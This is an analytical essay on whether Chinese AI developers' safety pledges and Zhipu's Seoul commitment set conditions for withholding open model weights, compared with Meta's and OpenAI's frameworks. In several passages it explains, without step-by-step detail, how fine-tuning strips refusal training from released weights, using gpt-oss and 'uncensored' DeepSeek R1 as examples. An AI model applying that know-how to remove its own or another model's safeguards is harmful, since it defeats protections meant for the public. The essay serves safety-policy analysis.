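# Conditions for withholding model weights in Chinese AI developers' safety pledges

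## What a condition for withholding weights would have to say

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can let anyone download them, which is called an open-weight release. Graham Webster of Stanford notes in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026) that China's top developers have generally published their weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) are among the best known. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

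Chinese developers have signed pledges and published documents about severe risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. Those texts can be checked for a withholding condition, a stated rule naming the circumstances in which the developer will not publish a model's weights. These rules can be hard to identify because many sentences look like one but would let the developer publish the weights in any circumstances.

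### Hosted access, open weights and copies

With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and the model stays there, so the developer can monitor how people use it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), for instance, describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for problems the company's tests missed. A host can also filter inputs and outputs, limit request rates, check identities and keep logs. If somebody finds a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, the developer can fix the flaw the same day, close the account, or switch the model off for everybody. Hosted models still get misused, but the developer can act on the misuse afterwards.

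When a developer releases a model's weights, users can run their own copies on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests or shut the model off. This need not take much hardware. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, takes up about 61 gibibytes and runs on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are out, a determined attacker can retrain the model for harm, and the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

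Retraining matters because a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before releasing it. Further training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its general ability. Others have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including DeepSeek's R1.

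A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can delete the download page, and Webster thinks some firms might do so to comply formally if the Chinese government restricted open models, but he expects no practical effect because copies would stay online. Everyone who downloaded the file has the whole working model and can upload it elsewhere. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it only gives the developer grounds for a complaint, not a way to stop anyone. Releasing a safer version doesn't help much, because the old one still works. A withholding condition therefore has to apply before the upload, which also changes how to weigh the benefits of release against its drawbacks.

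Developers can give a model to a few chosen testers, then offer hosted access, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Only publishing the weights is irreversible, which is a reason to want a rule about that step in particular.

### Four parts

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, and nine, though not quite the same nine, set conditions for halting deployment. The paper's list of elements also covers how hard a developer tries to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, when it tests, and who is accountable for the result. For the narrower question of withholding weights, these elements can be reduced to four.

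A usable condition needs a trigger that names an ability and a level of that ability. "Cybersecurity risk" doesn't qualify because it names only a topic. OpenAI's policy has a trigger for biology, though one without a number. It is met when the model can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide, in creating known biological threats. The fixed date matters because if a developer compares its model only with whatever is already on the internet, the trigger moves each time somebody publishes a stronger model.

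A condition for withholding weights has to require the developer to test, before release, what the model could do after someone has modified it. Testing the version the developer ships would measure the wrong thing, because outsiders who have the weights can train away its refusals.

The condition must also specify the action, and distinguish withholding the weights from withholding the model entirely. A model whose weights are too risky to release might still be acceptable on a server with monitoring and filters. If the rule offers only release or no release, caution becomes very expensive because the company also loses its hosted revenue, so it would probably be slow to conclude that the trigger has been met. A rule that allows "deployment with safeguards" may be too permissive, because it could allow the developer to release weights while relying on safeguards that work only on its own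 servers.

Finally, a named person or the holder of a specific position has to decide whether the condition has been met and report the result. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the company followed the rule or forgot it.

Here are two invented sentences. No company wrote either of them.

> We attach great importance to the risks of open release and take appropriate measures at every stage.

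> If a model solves more than half of a fixed set of professional hacking tasks after our staff have fine-tuned it for misuse, we will not publish its weights. The chief scientist makes this decision and publishes the test result within thirty days.

Nothing the company could do would clearly breach the first sentence. If it published a model that turned out to be excellent at writing malware, it could reply that it had filtered the training data, that filtering is a measure, and that it had judged the measure appropriate. The company would breach the second sentence if the model solved 60% of the tasks and it published the weights anyway. The second sentence may still be a bad rule, since half may be the wrong threshold and the tasks may be the wrong tasks, but it gives critics a specific number to dispute.

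### Meta's rule of February 2025

The clearest real example comes from Meta, the American company whose Llama models had made it a leading publisher of open weights. On 3 February 2025 it issued its Frontier AI Framework, in line with a voluntary international pledge it had signed in Seoul the year before. Meta (2025) sorted models into three risk levels and attached a consequence to each. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, and the last column below gives the new consequences.

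| Risk level | What put a model there in 2025 | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | It gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario without enabling one | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | It gave no significant uplift | Release | Deploy |

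"Uplift" is the improvement a person gets from the model compared with existing tools. A threat scenario is an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. One of Meta's scenarios was that the model would automatically find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and would do so far more cheaply or quickly. Others were that small groups of unskilled people would succeed at the laboratory work needed for known chemical or biological weapons.

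Meta's condition includes the trigger, one of the four parts, and states it in words. It gives no figure for "significant", and Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to provide one. Meta also counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning those nobody could already bring about with existing tools, so the rule included a comparison with the rest of the world.

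Meta applied the test before release, considering how it planned to release the model and what tools an attacker might add to it. It had no fixed set of evaluations and chose them for each model.

Meta's framework was clear about what would happen if a model was rated High. Meta would not release it externally, and only a core research team would have access. This covered more than weights, since outsiders could not have used the model on Meta's servers either. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, nevertheless describes the document as mostly a promise not to release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. That seems fair given Meta's habit of releasing weights, though the post also calls the commitment very high-level and the bar for cyber outcomes very high.

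The main weakness is that Meta set the threshold, judged the evidence and did not have to account to anyone for a model it withheld. An unnamed leadership team approved releases, and unnamed "senior-level decision-makers" made the final judgment on uplift. Meta said it would keep publishing model cards and research papers, but it did not promise to announce a High rating. The rule was much better than a promise of "appropriate measures" because it was specific enough to be broken, but a breach might have been visible only from inside the company.

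### What replaced it

The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, records the main revision, which replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for High models. This removes a flat prohibition but loosens the policy less than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 text, staff were already supposed to mitigate a High model down to Moderate, and a Moderate model could be released.

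In other respects the new document is much closer to a usable condition for weights. Meta now defines "open release" separately from "closed release" and assesses the risk of each planned form of deployment. Before it publishes weights, it must train the model further in the dangerous domains to see how capable an attacker could make it. It must also assume that attackers can change the model's behaviour by further training. If a model succeeds at 75% or more of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High for that form of deployment and holds the deployment back until harder tests are done. The document makes two officers responsible, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also promises a public report for each frontier release, closed or open, and an update if a closed model later becomes an open one.

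Meta never states that it will withhold the weights of a model that meets a specific description. Readers have to infer the condition, and they more or less can. Safeguards on open weights have to hold against someone who can retrain the model, and refusal training alone evidently doesn't, so Meta should not publish the weights of a High model that has no better protection. But Meta decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

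Meta soon used the "mitigate, then release" route. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta could not rule out High risk in either the chemical and biological domain or the cyber domain before safeguards. It judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with the safeguards in place, and released the model. Outsiders can at least see from the report that the threshold applied, which the 2025 rule did not guarantee.

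Meta's choices about weights since then are harder to trace to a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that the company would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. On 15 October, Meta released a large open model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. This practice may be sensible, but it is not a capability threshold, because "most advanced" only ranks a model against Meta's other models. That rank changes when Meta builds a stronger model,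 even though the older model is no less dangerous than before.

### Testing for misuse before the upload

OpenAI had already shown in August 2025 what the test might look like. Before it published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, simulating a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on most measures, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold. The training improved the model a good deal in biology but hardly at all in hacking.

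OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. Outside reviewers, including METR, had made 22 recommendations on the method; OpenAI acted on 11 and published an account of the process. So there was a trigger, a test on the right model, the fine-tuned one, and a committee whose finding the public could read. The required action is less specific. In the wording that METR quotes, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, which covers deployment in general and does not address weights separately.

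OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, to see whether it would add much to what people could already download. Two of these came out during the testing, and they helped OpenAI conclude that its own release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each developer checks only the marginal risk, the danger that its release adds to what is already available, a series of small steps can make open models highly dangerous even though no single release adds much risk. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

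None of these American documents meets every criterion, and it would be unfair to expect more of a Chinese one. But each contains at least one commitment specific enough that a reader could tell if the company broke it. The same criteria apply to every Chinese text below. Each should specify which ability at what level triggers the condition, how the company measures it before release, what happens to the weights as a result, and who makes and reports the decision.

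## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, rated it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which all publish model weights, so the pledge was an obvious place to agree on when to withhold them. The full text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has one clause on open release, which in English reads "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The clause does not specify when weights should be withheld.

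### Organisers and signatories

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched the pledge with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because CAICT runs AIIA's secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA.

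The pledge has no binding enforcement, but its connection to the ministry may give it some force. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that industry initiatives in China tend to follow government priorities, and that the alliance's work has become law before. China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes incorporated recommendations that the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020. If the pledge also became law, the wording of its open-source clause would matter much more.

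The signatories include the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with Ant and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which also signed, are start-ups that build large language models. The other seven are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. The English list uses legal names, so DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology.

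Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the signatories. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That brought the total to twenty-two, still without Moonshot. Alibaba signed, and Singer calls Moonshot an Alibaba-sponsored start-up, but nothing in the text extends a signatory's commitments to companies it backs. Moonshot may have declined to sign or may not have been asked. Either way, nobody can hold it to this pledge when it publishes a model.

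### The six commitments

Commitment I concerns organisation. Each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. The commitment also contains the open-source clause, right after a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

Under Commitment II, companies promise to red-team their models (have experts attack them to find out how they fail) before every release or update. For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where a model's mistake would hurt a customer. The list does not include hacking or biological weapons, though companies can also test for them.

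Commitments III and IV deal with data and infrastructure. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, the insertion of corrupted examples into training data, and to encrypt the data they handle in operation. They also promise to attack their own systems regularly to find weaknesses and to have a plan for incidents. Most of these measures presuppose that users access the model through the company's servers.

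In Commitment V, on transparency, companies promise to disclose how they govern safety, to give clear information about a model's abilities and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. In Commitment VI, they promise to do safety research, particularly on agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on AI in robots and other physical machines, and to share the findings.

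### The clause on open release

The Chinese wording of the clause is less accommodating than the English. It appears in *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a CAICT article reprinted by the security news site Secrss, which includes a revised version of the pledge in both languages. CAICT published that version in July 2025, but Concordia AI reports that the first five commitments had not changed, so the wording is probably the same as in December 2024.

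The Chinese is 开源时采取相应的安全措施, literally "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". "When open-sourcing" implies that the company has already decided to publish. In English, one could just about argue that cancelling an open-source initiative is a safety measure "for" it. That argument is harder to make in Chinese, because withholding a model can hardly count as a measure taken while open-sourcing it.

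"Corresponding" is a bit more demanding than "appropriate", because the measures have to correspond to something. If they have to suit open release, a filter on the company's own servers wouldn't count. If they have to match the danger of the particular model, a more dangerous model would need stronger measures. Either reading would be useful, but the text doesn't indicate what the measures should correspond to, and 相应 is a stock word in Chinese official prose that often means little more than "relevant".

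It is also unclear whether the clause is mainly about weights, because it covers everything companies open-source, including programming tools and datasets. A company that checked a software library for security holes before publishing it would have taken a safety measure when open-sourcing.

Suppose that a signatory's red team finds that a new model can break into company networks with very little human help. The company has kept Commitment II, which requires testing but specifies no result that would stop a release. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a paragraph on cyber risk to the documentation, and uploads the weights. A month later, somebody trains the refusals away, much as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. The company has still kept its promises, because it took measures when it open-sourced the model and the commitments let it judge whether those measures were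 appropriate.

The pledge neither specifies a condition for withholding weights nor commits companies to withhold them. It does require testing, and a company that uploaded a model without any red-teaming would plainly break it. But the company need only test the model as it stands, not the version that an attacker could make from it. The leader whom each company appoints under Commitment I could decide whether to release weights, but the text gives this leader no say over releases and no duty to report on them. Commitment V comes closest to such a duty, but it covers capabilities, limitations and potential risks only in general terms. A company can describe all of these without publishing a test result or explaining why it released a model.

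### Could a baseline be a threshold?

The phrase "realistic safety risk baselines" could most easily be read as allowing for a condition on withholding model weights. If a baseline is a level of risk that a model must not exceed, every signatory has promised to set a threshold, and the only remaining question is which threshold each company chose.

Signatories promise to define their baselines "proactively", which suggests that they do so before they know how a given model will perform. The open-source clause follows immediately, so its "corresponding" measures could be the ones that correspond to the baseline. On that reading, a company measures its model against a level it has set and acts on the result. CAICT seems to have had something similar in mind. Concordia AI reports that when CAICT asked signatories in early 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to OpenAI's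 Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Both documents tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A company that adopted such a rule for weights could fairly call it its baseline.

The first argument against reading "baseline" as a condition for withholding weights is the word's usual meaning. In information security, a baseline is normally a minimum set of protections, such as changing every server's default password and closing its unused connections. A system that falls short gets more protection and then goes into service. In this sense, a baseline would determine what a company adds to a model before release, rather than the level of ability at which it withholds the weights.

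The adjective "realistic" doesn't help either, because it translates 符合实际需求的, literally "that fit actual needs", and the company presumably decides what its needs are. If its business depends on wide adoption of its open models, a baseline that fits its needs could be very lenient. The company does not have to publish the baseline or take any specific action when a model crosses it.

People who compared the pledge with the Seoul commitments, the international pledge of May 2024, found no thresholds in it. Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on them. Singer finds the two texts strikingly similar but considers this one of their main differences. He says the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what companies do when a model reaches them, while the Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure and a separate line on open source. He suggests that red lines may have looked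 too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. This explanation is a guess about motives, though it is consistent with the text.

It is also unclear what "safety" means in the pledge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Under these standards, developers red-team a model using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." Ten of the pledge's seventeen original signatories had input into the standards, so China Media Project concludes that the standards probably show how the industry understands the pledge's language about safety.

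This goes too far as an account of the whole pledge. Commitment II covers performance in medicine and finance, which has little to do with political content, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned publicly in July 2025 that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. But it does show how easily a company could define a safety baseline, test against it and pass without learning anything about dangerous abilities, since a model can be very guarded on political questions and still be excellent at writing malware. When China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave stock answers about government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some.

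On balance, the weaker reading of "baseline" is more natural. A signatory can set a threshold for withholding weights and call it a baseline, but one that doesn't hasn't broken the pledge.

### What the signatories disclosed

Any company that had set a threshold could have reported it in the follow-up. CAICT asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. It planned to compile the best practices into a guide for the industry.

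The results came out in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and the alliance set up. The site briefly summarizes 43 common practices, arranged under the six commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little insight into what individual companies do, and its account mentions no practice that concerns withholding weights. Even a summary of this kind about open release wouldn't tell a reader whether DeepSeek, for example, has a level of hacking ability at which it would withhold a model's weights.

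The lack of any reported rule about weights is some evidence that such rules were rare in mid-2025. A company could have kept its rule private, but it had good reason to disclose it. The signatories had promised in Commitment V to disclose their safety governance "proactively", CAICT had pointed them to two American documents with explicit thresholds, and disclosure would have made a company look better than its competitors. The evidence is not strong, though, because the summaries leave out so much detail.

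### The disputed second round

Also in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference. CnAISDA is a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, listed DeepSeek among the important names "conspicuously absent" from this "second round of commitments", which seems to imply that DeepSeek had backed away from its promises. A reader objected beneath the article that the second round was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, so it had no signatures yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

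CAICT's own article, as reprinted by Secrss, partly supports both accounts. The framework is more than a work plan, since it rewrites Commitment VI, adds a Commitment VII on international cooperation, and has a preamble in the same solemn form as the original. But the members of CnAISDA launched it, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Yu presented the text with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another think tank. The article names no company as a signatory of the new version, though it says CAICT will next work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and on testing and verification.

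We can therefore infer very little from DeepSeek's absence. Elmgren and colleagues are right that the commitments had grown, but CAICT's article describes no round of company signatures that DeepSeek could have missed. The website supports this reading, since Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen and the 43 practices as covering six commitments rather than seven. The companies seem to have signed the December 2024 text. It is not clear from CAICT's article whether CAICT meant to collect new signatures for the longer text.

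The dispute matters little for open weights, because the open-source clause is the same in both versions, apart from "security and" before "safety" in the English. The more interesting change is in Commitment VI, which now includes a promise to assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent potential abuse "in high-risk scenarios". Taken literally, this could partly serve as a withholding condition, because developers would have to prevent abuse of an open-weight model before uploading it. But the framework never defines the scenarios, as Concordia AI also complains. Yu spoke of chemical and biological weapons at the session that launched the framework, so the organisers had examples available but left them out of the text.

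CAICT has continued to organise pledges. On 4 November 2026 it announced a pact on AI agents among twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's report, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), describes eight groups of measures and mentions no rule on open weights. It does mention monitoring agents while they run and a mechanism that cuts them off when they behave abnormally, which is more concrete than anything in the 2024 pledge about stopping a system. Like other safeguards on a hosted service, though, the cut-off wouldn't constrain someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model.

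## Zhipu's Seoul promise and the safety framework it called for

Zhipu signed a stricter pledge seven months before the AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, known as the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the signatories, which also included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Any rule Zhipu had about withholding weights would naturally belong in that framework, but Zhipu had not published its framework as of August 2026.

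### What Zhipu accepted

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs that the companies agreed to. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them. It also explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold can be based on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the deployment context, but it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed it.

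Under Paragraph IV, a company continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the risks left after mitigation would stay below its thresholds. If no mitigation can bring the risks down that far, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The AI Safety Commitments contain no comparable rule.

Under the pledge, each company sets its own thresholds by stating in its framework which risks it deems intolerable. Early accounts differed on this. The law firm Freshfields's *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* described it correctly, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* called the thresholds "agreed-upon", which could suggest a single standard for the whole industry. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but the pledge has no default threshold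 for a company that never sets one.

Nobody enforces the pledge. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned of severe risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The text sets no separate deadline for late joiners. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices. The Seoul commitments therefore cover fewer of the Chinese companies that publish weights than the domestic pledge does, but their signatories commit to more.

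### Whether publishing weights counts as deploying

Zhipu promised not to "deploy" a model whose risks it can't control. In software engineering, deploying a system usually means putting it into operation. Uploading weights does not put a model into operation, so one could argue that whoever runs a downloaded copy deploys it. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy".

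It mentions weights twice, both times about protecting "unreleased model weights", for instance from insiders. This gives some support to a narrow reading of the stop rule, because the drafters evidently thought of publishing weights as "releasing" them but did not use that word in the rule.

But under the narrow reading, a developer that offered its models only as downloads would, oddly, have fewer duties than a company that keeps its model on a monitored server, even though it gives up far more control. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks, including those of foreseeable misuse, before deploying it. If publishing weights were not deployment, the developer would never have to make this assessment, and the ban on deploying a dangerous model would never apply to it. Meta and the French company Mistral, both well known for open models, were among the original signatories,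 so the drafters can hardly have overlooked this way of distributing a model.

Other signatories have also treated publishing weights as a form of deployment. Meta's current framework includes "open release" in its list of planned deployments, and OpenAI put gpt-oss through its own framework before publishing the weights. Their practice doesn't settle what Zhipu meant when it signed, but both companies signed the same text and had no obvious reason to read it more strictly than necessary, so "deploy" most probably covers publishing weights.

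Even so, this general rule doesn't specify when a company should keep a model on its servers instead of publishing it. A framework could. Suppose that Zhipu set its threshold at a model that lets an untrained person break into a hospital's network, and a new GLM model had this capability. With filters, account checks and monitoring, Zhipu might judge the remaining risk of hosted access tolerable. If it published the weights, it would have to assume that somebody would train away the refusals, which would put the model over the threshold. Zhipu would therefore offer hosted access and withhold the weights. The Seoul text allows this, because thresholds can depend on the context of deployment, but it doesn't require companies to treat the two forms of access separately.

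The definition of "frontier AI" may give companies another way to avoid the pledge, which applies only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On a strict reading, a company that stays six months behind the leaders never builds a frontier model and so never has to apply the pledge.

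I doubt any signatory meant this.

Naver, Cohere and G42 have all published frameworks, though they do not lead the field either. If the strict reading were correct, Zhipu's signature would have meant little from the start.

### The missing framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, lists twelve companies that had published policies. Six signatories had not: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American start-up Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. No Chinese signatory had met the deadline, but some signatories from other countries had missed it too. A company can still publish a framework later, as Nvidia did after an older copy of METR's list had included it among the companies without one.

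Zhipu gave a different account at the time. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire for its index, and Zhipu has answered it three times. The answers relevant to a safety framework are below.

| Question | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the status of your safety framework? | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | No official framework published (yet) |
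| Do you have a written policy on notifying authorities when a model exceeds your "unacceptable-risk" threshold? | Yes, regulator only | Yes, regulator only | Yes, regulator only |
| Do you have a plan to keep artificial general intelligence under control? | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |

Zhipu could have published a framework in 2025 and later withdrawn it, but METR did not list one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, recommended that Zhipu publicise its full safety framework, which suggests that the full framework was not public at the time.

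A more likely explanation is that the questionnaire had no option for a framework that a company had written but not published. An employee with an internal document might have chosen "implementation in progress" as the closest fit. Zhipu may also have counted the AI Safety Commitments as its framework. Zhipu's answers about artificial general intelligence went from yes to no and back to yes within a year, so any single reply is weak evidence.

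The 2026 answer is easier to believe because it makes the company look worse and agrees with what others found. The Future of Life Institute says in the same edition that Zhipu has not published a framework. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. On 16 June, sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Zhipu had published no safety framework for the model and had not answered questions from TechCrunch.

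Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and listed companies describe their governance and business risks to investors. Such a description would fulfil the Seoul promise only if it set thresholds for severe risks and explained what the company would do when a model reached them. Zhipu later said it had published no official framework, which suggests that it doesn't regard any of its investor documents as one.

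METR's December 2025 list is the latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI. Neither company had published a framework by then, ten months after the Paris summit, but either could have done so since.

### Documents that can pass for a framework

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets list an "Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework" for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This is the revised industry pledge that CnAISDA released in July 2025. It sets out promises for companies in general and no company's thresholds, so it isn't a framework in the Seoul sense. The institute includes it "just for reference" and enters "Not Applicable" where it would otherwise describe how a company makes its risk limits measurable.

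The grading sheets also mistakenly quote a promise to prevent the abuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios" as part of what Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed in 2024. CAICT added that promise to the text in 2025, and the companies appear to have signed only the earlier version.

Zhipu answered yes when asked in the questionnaire whether it had a formal, written policy for notifying regulators if tests show that a model exceeds the level of risk that "bars deployment" under its own framework. This implies that Zhipu has such a level. If "deployment" includes publishing weights, that level would be a private condition for withholding them.

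But Zhipu may have meant only a procedure for complying with Chinese rules from 2023, which require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report to the authorities. A company with such a procedure in writing could plausibly have answered yes without having any threshold for hacking or biological weapons. Zhipu gave a multiple-choice answer with no explanation, so it is unclear which it meant.

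Zhipu also said in its answers that in an emergency it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, restrict particular abilities at short notice, and call on a named incident commander and a team on duty around the clock. These are serious measures for a hosted service, and more than many companies claim to have, but they would not affect copies of GLM on other people's computers.

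Zhipu's 2025 answers about testing were more relevant to open weights. It told the Future of Life Institute that before releasing its flagship model, it had trained versions to excel at dangerous tasks in several fields, including biology, chemistry and hacking. This is the right kind of test for weights that anyone can retrain, but Zhipu did not say which result would have stopped the release.

Measured against the four parts of a usable condition, Zhipu has described a relevant test and a duty to inform the regulator, but it has not disclosed a trigger, what happens to the weights, or who decides. In 2026 it described its "Safety Center" as a team working on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's refusals. Someone at Zhipu can evidently postpone an upload, since the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according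 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay could reflect a private threshold or a decision made for that one model.

### Whether the stop rule works without thresholds

There is a good case that Zhipu already has a stop rule. When they signed, the organisations committed in paragraph IV not to deploy a model in the extreme case, and that commitment does not depend on their publishing a framework first. It would be absurd to read the agreement as letting a company escape this commitment by breaking its easier promise to publish one.

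Some models would also exceed any threshold that a company could defend in public. If Zhipu's staff found that a retrained GLM could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, and the company published the weights anyway, it could hardly justify the release by saying that it had not defined "intolerable".

Most decisions won't be so clear. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and if a company has defined none, there is nothing to compare the risks with. CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. People can disagree about whether weights with that ability were too dangerous to publish. Because Zhipu had set no threshold beforehand, it can tell critics that it judged the risks tolerable, and they can't show that it broke its own rule.

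Setting the threshold in advance also makes a company less tempted to put it just above whatever the tests find. That temptation is strong because, by the time the company knows how dangerous a model is, it has paid for the training and its competitors may be about to release their own models.

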